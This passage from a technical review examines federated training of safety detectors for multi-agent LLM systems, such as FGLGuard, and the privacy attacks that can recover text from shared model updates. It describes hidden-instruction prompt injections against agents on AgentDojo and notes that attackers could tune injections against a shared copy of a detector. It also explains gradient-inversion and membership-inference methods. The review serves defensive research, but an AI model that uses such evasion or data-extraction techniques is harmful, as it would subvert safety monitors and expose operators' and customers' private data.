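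Each operator then trains the detector on its own episodes by minimising:

classification error + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ⁽ʳ⁾‖²

The first part measures how badly the risk scores fit the labels. The second is a penalty that grows with the distance between the operator's weights θ and the shared weights θ⁽ʳ⁾ it received in round r. Without the penalty, an operator with few unsafe episodes could drift towards a model that classifies everything as safe. The penalty is based on an existing method called FedProx.

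Yu and colleagues set μ to 0.01, a light penalty. Suppose a shared weight is 1, and the error on an operator's data is a/2 times the squared distance from 3. The weight that minimises the error plus the penalty is (3a + 0.01) / (a + 0.01). The weight moves to 2.98 if the data strongly support the change (a = 1), but only to 2 if they barely support it (a = 0.01). The penalty therefore mainly limits changes for which the operator has little evidence.

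The server combines the results with a rule that gives each domain, such as travel or banking, the same total weight. For participant k:

αₖ = (1/D) × (Nₖ / total N in k's domain)

D is the number of domains, and Nₖ is the number of nodes in the participant's training data, counting an agent once for every episode it appears in. The table shows the effect for three operators.

| Operator | Domain | Nodes | Weight by size | Domain-balanced weight |
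|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Travel | 600 | 60% | 37.5% |
| B | Travel | 200 | 20% | 12.5% |
| C | Banking | 200 | 20% | 50% |

Operator C gains the most because it is alone in its domain. An operator cannot increase its weight by splitting into two operators within the same domain, but it could by claiming a domain of its own, so someone has to decide what counts as a separate domain.

Yu and colleagues report that domain balancing raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.797 on one small domain and from 0.519 to 0.589 on another, but lowered it from 0.704 to 0.673 on the largest. According to the supplement, however, each domain in this experiment contributed 1,000 nodes, so weighting by nodes and balancing by domain would both give every participant the same weight. The size-weighted version may have counted episodes instead, but the experiment as described does not establish what domain balancing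 adds.

Other systems weight participants by performance. Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues (2026) train a detector of attacks on networks of connected devices, not on agents, in *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation*. They give each participant a trust score of about 1 divided by its training error. Two participants with errors of 0.1 and 0.4 would get 80% and 20% of the weight. This reduces the influence of faulty participants but, like weighting by agents' trust scores, could also give too little weight to an operator facing a new kind of attack.

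### From a risk score to a decision

After training, the server chooses the threshold τ above which FGLGuard blocks an answer. It picks the τ that catches the most unsafe episodes while blocking at most a fixed share ρ of the safe ones:

maximise recall(τ), subject to false-alarm rate(τ) ≤ ρ

Recall is the share of unsafe episodes that the detector catches. Yu and colleagues mostly set ρ to 10%. To make the choice, the server needs a risk score and a label for each validation episode, so every operator sends it these pairs. The pairs contain no text, but the server can use them to count how many of an operator's validation episodes were unsafe.

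The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit on the validation episodes, but it may exceed the limit on new ones. On Agent-SafetyBench, the largest of the benchmarks, the four participants together set aside about 160 episodes for validation, of which about 88 were safe. A 10% limit allows eight false alarms among those 88. With so few episodes, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 5% and 17%.

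FGLGuard also checks an agent's neighbours before deciding. The score it compares with the threshold is the highest among the acting agent and the agents that write to it directly:

ŝⱼ = max(sⱼ, highest sᵢ among agents i that send messages to j)

If the payer scores 0.2 and the planner 0.8, the payer's answer counts as 0.8, and a threshold of 0.6 would block it. This catches harm that starts one step upstream, but a single wrong score can block several agents, so the server computes the threshold from scores that already include the neighbour check.

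After a block, an agent gets one rewrite, which has to pass the same check. In the Agent-SafetyBench experiments, only 6 of 74 rewrites passed.

On that benchmark, FGLGuard guarded only the final answer. Guarding tool calls as well reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 72.5% to 66.4%, and raised the share of episodes counted as safe only from 64.5% to 65.5%. But an unsafe episode counted as safe whenever the guard blocked it, even if a harmful tool call had already gone through. The safety figure therefore doesn't capture the main benefit of guarding tool calls, which is stopping a payment or deletion before it happens. Operators whose agents can move money still have good reason to guard tool calls.

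### Detection results

The main experiment used three benchmarks. On Agent-SafetyBench, groups of four agents running on GPT-5 nano carried out 2,000 tasks. R-Judge has 568 human-labelled records of agents' behaviour. AgentDojo hides instructions in the data that agents read and uses a program to check whether the agents carried them out. Yu and colleagues used 239 records from it.

Four simulated participants split each benchmark's training data and trained for 40 rounds. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five random seeds.

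| Detector and training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on other data | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Local training only | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| G-Safeguard, trained on pooled data | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard, federated | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

The first row shows why operators cannot just download a finished detector. This version of G-Safeguard scored 0.999 on the kind of synthetic attack it had trained on but was close to guessing on Agent-SafetyBench. BlindGuard and XG-Guard, which need no labels and look for an agent that behaves differently from the rest, did no better there, scoring 0.456 and 0.485. Yu and colleagues explain that when a group becomes unsafe without a planted attacker, its agents tend to drift together, so none of them stands out.

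The best reason for operators to join is that federated training outperformed local training, raising AUROC by 0.060, 0.133 and 0.096 on the three benchmarks. But each participant had only a quarter of the data, so an operator with many more episodes of its own would probably gain less.

### Whether federation beats pooling

Yu and colleagues say that FGLGuard exceeds the "centralized ceiling", the result of training on pooled data. Their table seems to support this, but it compares FGLGuard with a different detector, G-Safeguard, trained on pooled data. According to Yu and colleagues, G-Safeguard builds a node's features from incoming edges, so an agent that receives no messages has no features, while FGLGuard uses the agent's own writing. Wang and colleagues' formula for G-Safeguard also starts from the agent's own writing, so the published design and the version in the experiment may differ.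 Agents without incoming messages are common in groups of four with few connections, so better features could explain FGLGuard's lead even if federation contributed nothing.

The drift penalty may also have helped for reasons unrelated to federation. Within a single domain, it is the only difference between FGLGuard and plain federated averaging, and it raised AUROC on all three benchmarks. But the experiment assigned episodes to participants at random, so they all had a similar mix of data and their models should have drifted apart little. The penalty probably reduced overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, and pooled training can use similar protection.

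On AgentDojo, the lead over pooling is only 0.004 in AUROC. The test set had 47 records, about 18 unsafe and 29 safe. AUROC compares every unsafe record with every safe one, about 522 pairs here, so the lead corresponds to about two pairs.

A second experiment is closer to a fair comparison. Eight participants, two from each of four domains, trained one detector, and Yu and colleagues trained another on the same data pooled in one place, for the same number of passes.

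| Domain | Federated | Pooled | Detectors from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool attacks | 0.998 | 0.998 | Near chance |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 | Near chance |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 | Near chance |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 | Near chance |

Federated and pooled training performed about equally well here, with pooled training ahead on AgentDojo. This suggests that federation can come close to pooled training, but not that it is better. The evidence does not include a test of FGLGuard itself trained on all of a benchmark's data in one place, with the same features and penalty.

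This experiment also does not show whether an operator should join a federation with operators in other domains. Yu and colleagues compared the shared detector with detectors trained on other domains, which averaged only 0.537–0.573, but not with one trained only on the operator's own domain. An operator needs that second comparison to calculate its collaboration gain.

### Skewed data and rare attacks

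Yu and colleagues divided the Agent-SafetyBench episodes so that each participant had mostly safe or mostly unsafe ones, to imitate the skewed data that real operators are likely to have. In the most extreme split, half of the participants had no unsafe episodes, and FGLGuard's AUROC fell to 0.578, compared with 0.522 for plain averaging and 0.509 for local training. The drift penalty helped, but the result is still too close to guessing to be useful. The AUROC of pooled training stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 regardless of the skew, so the data still contained information that federated training failed to extract.

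Such extreme skew is unlikely, but most operators would see a far smaller share of unsafe episodes than the benchmark's 38% to 53%. In a further test, only 5% of episodes were unsafe and the data were strongly skewed. The detector caught 22.1% of the unsafe episodes while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the safe ones. In 1,000 episodes, it would catch about 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and could raise up to 95 false alarms, in which case only about one alarm in ten would be real.

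Giving unsafe episodes more weight, the usual remedy for such a shortage, made the detector much worse. The share of unsafe episodes it caught dropped to 0.9%, because a handful of them, each counted 19 times, dominated the training.

FGLGuard's performance also depended on the number of agents and the model they ran on. With three agents instead of four, its AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench was only 0.550, because the final agent often received no messages. With eight agents, it was 0.784. When the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, it was 0.637, even after Yu and colleagues retrained the detector for that model.

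### The live AgentDojo test

Yu and colleagues also ran FGLGuard alongside working agents on AgentDojo. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40.1% (95% confidence interval 33–46%) to 23.0% (18–28%), a relative reduction of 43%. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The benchmark's own program checked whether each attack had succeeded, which makes this better evidence than the results that rely on an automated judge.

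The evidence comparing training methods is weaker. With a pooled detector, 26.2% of attacks succeeded, a rate inside FGLGuard's confidence interval. Yu and colleagues ran the live test with only one random seed, so they can't show how much the result would vary if they trained the detector again. With the four locally trained detectors, attack success ranged from 15.9% to 39.8%. The best of them let fewer attacks succeed than FGLGuard did, but a detector can also stop attacks by blocking almost everything.

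The agents completed 57.5% of ordinary tasks without a guard and 65.0% with FGLGuard. A guard that only blocks or rewrites probably wouldn't make agents more capable. The percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 40 tasks, in which case the difference would be three tasks.

All attacks used the same style of hidden instruction, and no attacker adapted to the detector. Every participant in a federation has a copy of the detector, and attackers who can test their instructions against a copy would probably succeed more often.

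FGLGuard has about half a million weights, and a check takes roughly 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about two seconds for a guard that calls a language model. An operator could therefore check every answer with little added computation or delay.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test with malicious participants, secure aggregation or differential privacy. In the published procedure, each participant sends its weights and node count to the server individually. Secure aggregation could hide the individual weights, but the operators would need a separate way to protect the risk scores and labels they send for choosing the threshold. Yu and colleagues call the method private because raw traces stay local, but they did not measure how much the updates reveal.

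### Whether a detector needs the graph

The records in two of FGLGuard's three benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentDojo, did not come with a network of agents. Yu and colleagues arranged them as chains, so good results on these two benchmarks do not show that the pattern of communication matters.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested the value of a graph more directly, though without federation. The graph's nodes are an agent's tool calls, and its edges connect calls that follow one another or pass data along. The best detectors, which reached an AUROC of 0.975, were collections of decision trees that used averages and maximums of the text embeddings and did not use the graph. The graph gave a small advantage among neural networks, where a graph network reached 0.917 and an ordinary network without the graph reached 0.896.

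Decision trees have no common set of weights to average, so operators could not train them with federated averaging. If the best detector for an operator's data is a set of trees, the operators would have to combine the trees another way or accept a weaker model.

The study also shows that a detector's score can be inflated by testing it on tasks it saw in training. A detector that used only tool names, a code for the arguments and the length of responses scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 when the test used new tasks. In the first case, it had mostly learned to recognise tasks. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem on Agent-SafetyBench by using different tasks for training and testing.

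Text embeddings raised the score on new tasks to 0.891, so the most useful signal came from the most sensitive part of the trace. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the safe ones from eight, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the model, which would also inflate Zavrak's figures.

Graph detectors also have trouble when agents don't take turns. G-Safeguard and FGLGuard divide a conversation into rounds, but agents in many real systems start work whenever a task arrives. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested graph-based detectors in both settings using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. F1 was 0.72 when agents took turns and 0.38 when they didn't.

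Xu and colleagues' own method scored 0.94 and 0.93. It records the activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it works, and flags an agent when these differ too much from their average during normal work. Operators need access to the model's internals to use it, which rules out most models that companies sell as an online service. The method pushes a flagged agent's activations back towards the average instead of cutting the agent off. With this correction, agents completed 97% of tasks, compared with 83% when a guard isolated the flagged agents.

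### Other detectors trained federally

Zavrak's detectors and the method of Xu and colleagues have not been trained with federated learning. Three smaller projects have tried it on related security problems, again with simulated participants. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) trains a classifier to detect malicious prompts. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) trains detectors on agents' traces. Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* presents a classifier of web addresses. This is a simpler, related problem, but agents that open links also face phishing.

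| Detector | Participants | Data | Federated result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayathilaka's prompt classifier | 3 | 509 prompts | 100% accuracy | 100% pooled |
| Iyer's trace detectors | 5 | 2,500 synthetic traces | Within 0.02 AUROC of local training | Local training |
| Mozilla.ai's phishing classifier | 10 | About 830,000 web addresses | 95.2% accuracy | 98.4% pooled |

Jayathilaka's classifier multiplies each number in a prompt's embedding by a weight and adds the results, so an update contains only a few hundred numbers. Two of the three participants had mostly malicious prompts and the third mostly harmless ones. The federated version and the version trained on pooled data both classified all 102 test prompts correctly. Federated averaging can therefore work on skewed data when the problem is easy, but because both versions scored perfectly, the test cannot show how much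 federation reduces accuracy. Jayathilaka attributes the perfect scores to the small, controlled dataset. The experiment did not use secure aggregation or differential privacy.

The federated phishing classifier misclassified 4.8% of addresses, compared with 1.6% for the version trained on pooled data. But the federated version was trained for only three rounds, with one pass through each participant's data per round, while the pooled version had 20 passes. Longer federated training might have closed much of the gap. Mozilla.ai also gave every participant a random, balanced share of the addresses, which it describes as an idealised scenario.

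Iyer tested whether detectors recognise kinds of attack that were missing from their training. One detector used signs in the conversation, such as phrases typical of an injected instruction. The other, which Iyer calls structural, reduced each trace to a sequence of general steps, such as a user message, a tool call, its arguments and the result. The structural detector did much better on unfamiliar attacks that misuse tools, with an AUROC of 0.85 for hijacked tool calls, compared with 0.39 for the other detector. It did worse on social engineering, where an attacker persuades the agent with words (0.67 compared with 0.78).

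If this held for real traces, operators could use federated learning to train a detector on sequences that contain no private text. But the sequence leaves out which tool the agent used and what it did with it, so an agent that emails a file to a thief produces the same steps as one that emails it to the right customer. Iyer's detector probably worked because the synthetic attacks had different sequences from the safe traces. Zavrak's detector scored 0.640 without text, even though it knew the tools' names, and that result is a more realistic guide.

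Federation made no clear difference in Iyer's experiment, and Iyer concludes that the choice of features matters more than how participants combine their models. This doesn't contradict FGLGuard's gains over local training. In Iyer's experiment, local data may have been enough to learn the patterns, because each organisation had 500 traces, half of them malicious, and the traces contained few types of step.

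Iyer also ran the only test of differential privacy among these agent detectors. With a privacy budget of ε = 2.35, where lower values mean stronger privacy, the structural detector scored 0.72 on unfamiliar attacks. Without privacy protection, the same detector averaged 0.83 over the five kinds of attack, so protection lowered the score by about 0.11, roughly a third of the detector's advantage over guessing. Iyer instead compares the 0.72 with the 0.52 scored by the conversational detector without protection, which is a less suitable baseline for measuring the effect of privacy.

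Some work on shared detection uses the word "federated" without training a shared model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a signed feed of attack signatures that operators can download and verify with a key built into their software. At the time of writing, its only known use for language-model security was in prompt-shield, an open-source tool.

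## What shared updates reveal about private data

In recent experiments, attackers working under favourable conditions recovered whole sentences of private training text from language model updates. They recovered much less from large batches, long texts and ordinary LoRA adapters. The experiments used film reviews, emails, clinical notes and similar texts, not traces from AI agents.

### How a gradient can contain an example

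A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. Consider a detector with one layer, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias. For a single example x:

gradient for the weights = e × x
gradient for the bias = e

Here e reflects the size and direction of the error on that example. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this rule in their attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*. If the private example is (1, 0, 2) and e is 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.5, 0, 1) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so the division returns (1, 0, 2) exactly.

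A gradient computed from a batch of several examples combines their individual gradients. If the batch also contains (0, 1, 1) with an e of −0.25, the two gradients add up to (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (2, −1, 3), which matches neither example.

But the mixture still follows a pattern. For example, any mixture of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) has a third number equal to twice the first plus the second. A layer with several outputs produces several different mixtures of the same examples, and an attacker can work out the pattern from them. This is especially useful for text, because a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers that the attacker can look up. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that fit the pattern, which would rule out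 a token with the numbers (2, 1, 0).

DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, uses this test. It works while the batch contains fewer tokens than there are numbers in each token's list, typically hundreds or thousands. Beyond that, nearly every token fits, so the test is useless. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that the limit is much lower for a LoRA adapter, where DAGER can handle no more tokens than the adapter's rank. That rank is usually between 1 and 64, so even one sentence may be too long.

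### Reconstruction by search

An attacker can also search for data that would produce the observed update. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in 2019. The attacker starts with a guess, often random numbers, computes the gradient the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the real one. In the notation of Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the attacker looks for the input x and label y that minimise:

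d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x\*, y\*))

The private input and label are x\* and y\*, ∇L is the gradient, and d measures the distance between two gradients.

The search works better on images than on text, because changing a pixel slightly gives another possible image, but there is no word halfway between "refund" and "invoice". *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared the early attacks using ROUGE-1, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the recovered words match the originals, regardless of order. On a single short sentence, the 2019 method scored 58.6 and TAG, a text attack from 2021, scored 78.1. With eight sentences in the batch, the scores fell to 16.1 and 32.8.

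### What a server can recover today

Meerza and colleagues combine the search with the pattern in the gradients. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol and only examines the updates it receives. The table shows the results for batches of four short sentences. ROUGE-2, the score for word pairs, also depends on getting neighbouring words in the right order.

| Model | Words, all weights trained | Words, LoRA variant | Word pairs, all weights trained | Word pairs, LoRA variant |
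|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 90.1 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 91.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 96.6 | 55.7 | 93.1 | 36.3 |

LoRA made the attack less accurate, especially at putting words in order. From one film review, the attack recovered "Sandra bullock" but turned Hugh Grant into "hugh have granting". But an attacker may not need the correct order if the recovered words include a customer's name and an illness.

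Larger batches protected the text better. When all of BERT's weights were trained on clinical notes, the word recovery score fell from 86.6 for a single note to 50.9 for a batch of eight and 11.2 for a batch of 128.

Chen and colleagues' attack worked much better on another kind of adapter, the bottleneck adapter, which is a small network placed between a model's layers that compresses their outputs into a narrower layer and then expands them again. Its updates include gradients for both weights and biases, so an attacker can use the division described above. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the attack perfectly recovered batches of 128 short texts. On GPT-2 Large, it worked for batches of 32 texts but recovered nothing from batches of 64 on two of the three datasets.

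The attack can identify no more distinct tokens than the adapter's narrow layer has neurons. In the main experiments, that layer was half as wide as the model's own layers, so it could carry far more information than a LoRA adapter of rank 8. Chen and colleagues note that the attack does not apply directly to other methods such as LoRA. Their result is a good reason to avoid wide bottleneck adapters but weak evidence about the LoRA adapters that most agent proposals would use.

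Small amounts of noise or rounding also made DAGER fail, because a correct token no longer fitted the pattern exactly. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the tokens that come closest to fitting. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score stayed above 70 after the researchers added a little noise, while DAGER's fell almost to zero. Operators should therefore not assume that an update is safe just because an older attack fails on it.

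### A server that alters the model

A dishonest server can make LoRA updates leak more by changing the model it sends out. Sami and colleagues designed an attack in which the server changes both the numbers that mark each token's position and the adapter's starting values. Each column of the adapter's B matrix then responds almost entirely to the token in one position. This recreates the simplest case, in which a gradient is a multiple of one input. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens in each attacked layer, so attacking four layers reveals a 16-token text.

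The attack recovered single texts of this length almost perfectly from most models. It recovered 98–99.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts and 42–52% from batches of 64. The altered model puts every text in the same class, so an operator that tested it before training would notice. An operator that trained automatically might not, and the server needs only one round to carry out the attack.

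### An attack by another participant

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant can recover other participants' text without help from the server. The participant compares the model before and after a round to find the combined update, then subtracts its own contribution to get the average update of everyone else.

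The attack extracts tokens from the averaged gradient and builds candidate sentences from them. It then computes the gradient each candidate would produce and checks whether the average contains it. When it does, the attack subtracts that sentence's gradient from the average, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

In one test, the attack used the average of updates from four participants, each with 32 film-review sentences cut to at most 16 tokens. It recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 in later passes, and accepted no false ones. In the same study, *SOMP* (2026), an attack designed for a server facing long texts and large batches, recovered no complete sentences. Hiding individual updates from the server would not stop the new attack, because it uses only their total.

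The test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the participants trained all of its weights. The full attack works only on models whose layers have a certain internal structure, and a reduced version for other models is less precise. With 32 emails in the average, the attack recovered every text when texts were limited to 48 tokens, but far fewer when the limit was 96.

The attack also uses the language model to favour fluent sentences, which probably makes a randomly generated access key harder to recover than a customer's message. But the attack still recovered 48 of the 128 film-review sentences without this preference, so randomness alone may not protect a key.

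### Whether these attacks would work in practice

A single agent trace may contain thousands of tokens, and an operator may train on hundreds of traces in one round, which is far more text than in the most successful experiments. Federated averaging also lets participants take many training steps before they send an update, and each step changes the model that produces the next gradient. The survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024) found that attacks by a server that only observes often fail on such updates. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *SoK* that the threat to practical systems is limited.

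More recent evidence is mixed. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered just as many sentences under 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, so extra steps may not protect data reliably. But Valadi and colleagues concluded that a server that only observes is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised models, even from a batch of one image. The attack's failure is more convincing because they strengthened the existing version before testing it.

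The resistance still depended on how participants trained. One of three object-detection models became vulnerable when participants trained it in a mode normally used for running a finished model. The study also left out attackers who already know what the private data usually look like. An attacker on an agent platform might know this, because traces often repeat the same instructions and tool descriptions. Several authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software and benefits from reassuring results.

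According to *CENSOR* (2025), the risk of reconstruction is greatest in the first few passes through the training data. The one-layer example may explain this, since the gradient is the error e times the input, and e shrinks as the model learns. But a new kind of attack on an operator's agents could cause a large error even late in training, because the detector has not yet learned to recognise it. The traces most useful to a federation may therefore leak the most.

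Reconstructing whole traces from FGLGuard would be difficult. The detector trains on text embeddings, so an attacker would have to recover the embeddings and then turn them into text. An operator with 300 episodes of four agents would mix 1,200 averaged embeddings in each update. DAGER's test could not separate that many, because an embedding from the encoder that Yu and colleagues use has only 384 numbers. Smaller datasets would give less protection, and an attacker might still learn something without recovering the full text.

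Uncertainty about these risks has already affected a real project, in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Its models used tables of patient data, so experiments on images or text could not have resolved the uncertainty.

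### Membership inference

An attacker can learn something from an update without reconstructing a record. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or a good guess at one, and tests whether it was in the training data. Finding a customer's record there could reveal that the customer had complained to a certain company. Someone who sent a malicious instruction to many operators' agents could test for its exact wording to learn whether it had reached any of them. The attacker may also try to find out whether a particular operator took part in the training.

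Shrikanth and colleagues apply a test of this kind to each candidate sentence. For each distinct token in the sentence, the test estimates how strongly the sentence's gradient is present in the others' average update. It accepts the sentence only if at least three tokens give similar estimates and one of them is near the end. With sentences of up to eight tokens, the test accepted no false sentences, even with more participants or larger batches. With longer emails, a fifth of the accepted texts were wrong at a limit of 64 tokens and a third at 96.

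A match shows that somebody in the cohort had the text, but not who. An attacker who already knows the text doesn't have to find the right candidate, which is the hardest part of reconstruction. Long texts may therefore be safe from reconstruction but still open to this test.

### Property inference

In property inference, the attacker looks for a trait of the data, such as whether an operator's agents use a certain payment system, rather than a particular record. The vocabulary of the training data can reveal such a trait. In the film-review test, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of the 921 distinct tokens in the participants' data, with no false positives.

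This was possible because Pythia has a table with a row of weights for each input token, and a row changes only if its token appears in the training data. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so nearly every row changes. On GPT-2, the attack found 875 of 906 tokens, but only about a fifth of the tokens it listed were correct. An operator that trains only a LoRA adapter avoids this leak because the table stays fixed.

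For a detector, the share of unsafe examples is a revealing trait. Meerza and colleagues estimate how many examples in a batch have each label from the gradients of a model's final layer. The calculation is simple for a detector like FGLGuard, whose final layer produces one risk score. With the usual training error for yes-or-no labels:

average gradient for the final bias = average predicted risk − share of unsafe examples

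If the average predicted risk is 0.2 and the gradient is −0.3, half of the examples were unsafe. A server has to estimate the average risk, and several local training steps would make the result less exact. But even a rough estimate could show that attackers were targeting an operator, without revealing any text from the operator's traces.

### Distinctive operators, small cohorts and repeated rounds

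According to Kale, rare features, small cohorts, large updates and repeated rounds increase the risk of membership and property inference. A distinctive operator is easier to identify because what the attacker finds could not have come from other participants' data. If a federation has only one airline, evidence of flight rebookings in the federation's training data points to that airline. In a cohort of two, each participant can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's exactly.

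A simple calculation shows the effect of larger cohorts and more rounds. Suppose a record would raise one weight in its operator's update by 1, and that the same weight varies at random across the other operators' updates with a standard deviation of 1.

| Operators in the cohort | Rounds averaged | Effect of the record on the average | Random variation in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
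| 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In one round with 25 operators, random variation hides the record's effect. After 100 rounds in which the operator holding the record takes part, the effect is twice the random variation. This calculation assumes that the record has the same effect every round, so it exaggerates the danger if the model's error on that record shrinks during training. However, an attacker who knows which way the record would push each weight could detect it equally well in a single round by combining 100 independent weights, and an update may contain millions of weights.

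### Text embeddings

Morris and others showed in 2023 that attackers can turn sentence embeddings back into nearly the original wording. An attacker can guess a text, compute its embedding with the same encoder, and revise the guess until the two embeddings are close. Yu and colleagues therefore keep embeddings local, though operators sometimes treat them as a safe substitute for text because people can't read them.

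An embedding of a short customer message could therefore expose the customer's name and complaint. A single embedding of a long document represents much more text in the same number of values, so an attacker is more likely to recover the document's subject than its full text. A random access key in a long tool output would probably also be hard to recover. But an operator that splits its documents into short passages and shares an embedding of each, as many search systems do, loses much of this protection.

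### Validation scores, labels and participation records

The risk scores and labels that operators send to set FGLGuard's threshold reveal how well the detector works for each operator, as well as how many unsafe episodes the operator had. If an operator has 12 unsafe episodes and 9 of them score below the threshold, whoever runs the server can see that the detector misses most attacks on that operator.

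Exact scores also make membership inference possible. The server has the detector, so it can compute the score of an episode it suspects an operator recorded and look for the same number in the operator's list. A match to six decimal places would be strong evidence that the operator recorded that episode. The server would need the whole episode, since the score depends on what several agents wrote, but a company that hosts the agents or runs their language model may have the full text.

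Participation records contain no text from the traces, but they can still reveal information about operators. If an operator's pseudonym in Kale's scheme never changes, anyone with access to the records can follow that operator over time, and identifying the operator once would expose its whole history. Joining a task to detect fraud in a particular payment tool suggests that an operator uses the tool. If operators contribute only when they have new unsafe examples, a contribution is a sign of an attack.

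### Memorised text in the released model

The finished model may have memorised some of the training data, even if nobody can inspect the updates. Kale points out that secure aggregation does not prevent this, and that people can query a released model indefinitely. The information they can extract depends on the model's output. A detector that returns a risk score cannot output a customer's record, but an unusually confident score may suggest that a record was in its training data. A language model trained on traces can generate text, so somebody who enters the beginning of a record may get the rest.

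Models are especially likely to memorize text that appears many times, and agents' traces contain a lot of it. An operator's private instructions to its agents may appear in every trace, along with internal web addresses or a key that someone carelessly included. A leaked key is easier to remedy than a customer's leaked medical history, because an operator that notices the leak can replace the key within minutes but cannot change the history.

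Kale recommends testing models for memorised text before release and blocking any that disclose too much. The coordinator cannot search for private records it has never seen, so operators would have to do part of the testing themselves. An operator could place a unique fake key in its training data and check whether the model can complete it. Testing should start during training, because participants receive intermediate versions of the model before the release check.

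## How updates are hidden and what that costs

Operators can hide their updates in two ways. Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing any single update, and its main drawback is extra communication. Differential privacy uses noise to limit what anyone can learn from the combined updates or the finished model, and usually makes the model less accurate. The two protect against different attackers, so Kale recommends using both.

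### Masks that cancel

Suppose three operators, A, B and C, want to give the server the sum of their updates without revealing the individual updates. For simplicity, each update is a single number. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one operator adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Here A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on −2.

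| Operator | Update | Effect of the masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + 4 | 16 |
| B | 3 | − 7 − 2 | −6 |
| C | 2 | − 4 + 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The server receives 16, −6 and 0. It can learn little about the individual updates from these numbers, but they still add up to 10. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was.

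A real update may need millions of masks, but operators don't have to send them to one another. Each operator publishes one key and keeps another secret. It combines its secret key with another operator's public key to get a number that only the two of them can compute, and both use that number to generate the same list of masks.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version of this protocol, designed for mobile phones. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million numbers, it needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, which presents a design with lower overhead, reports that each participant's work in the 2017 protocol grows in proportion to the number of participants. This growth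 hardly matters for 25 operators, though it does for thousands of phones.

### Dropouts and collusion

If C disconnects before sending its value, the server gets 16 and −6, which add up to 10, although A and B's updates add up to 8. The extra 2 comes from the masks that A and B share with C. To deal with this, every participant splits its secret key into pieces in advance and gives one to each of the others. A set number of pieces, t, is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing. The server collects t pieces of C's key, computes C's masks and removes them from the total.

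A dishonest server could receive C's value and then claim that C had dropped out. With C's masks, it could turn the 0 back into 2. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares it in pieces too. The others give the server pieces of C's key if C dropped out, or pieces of C's second mask if C didn't, but never both, because the server could uncover C's update only with both.

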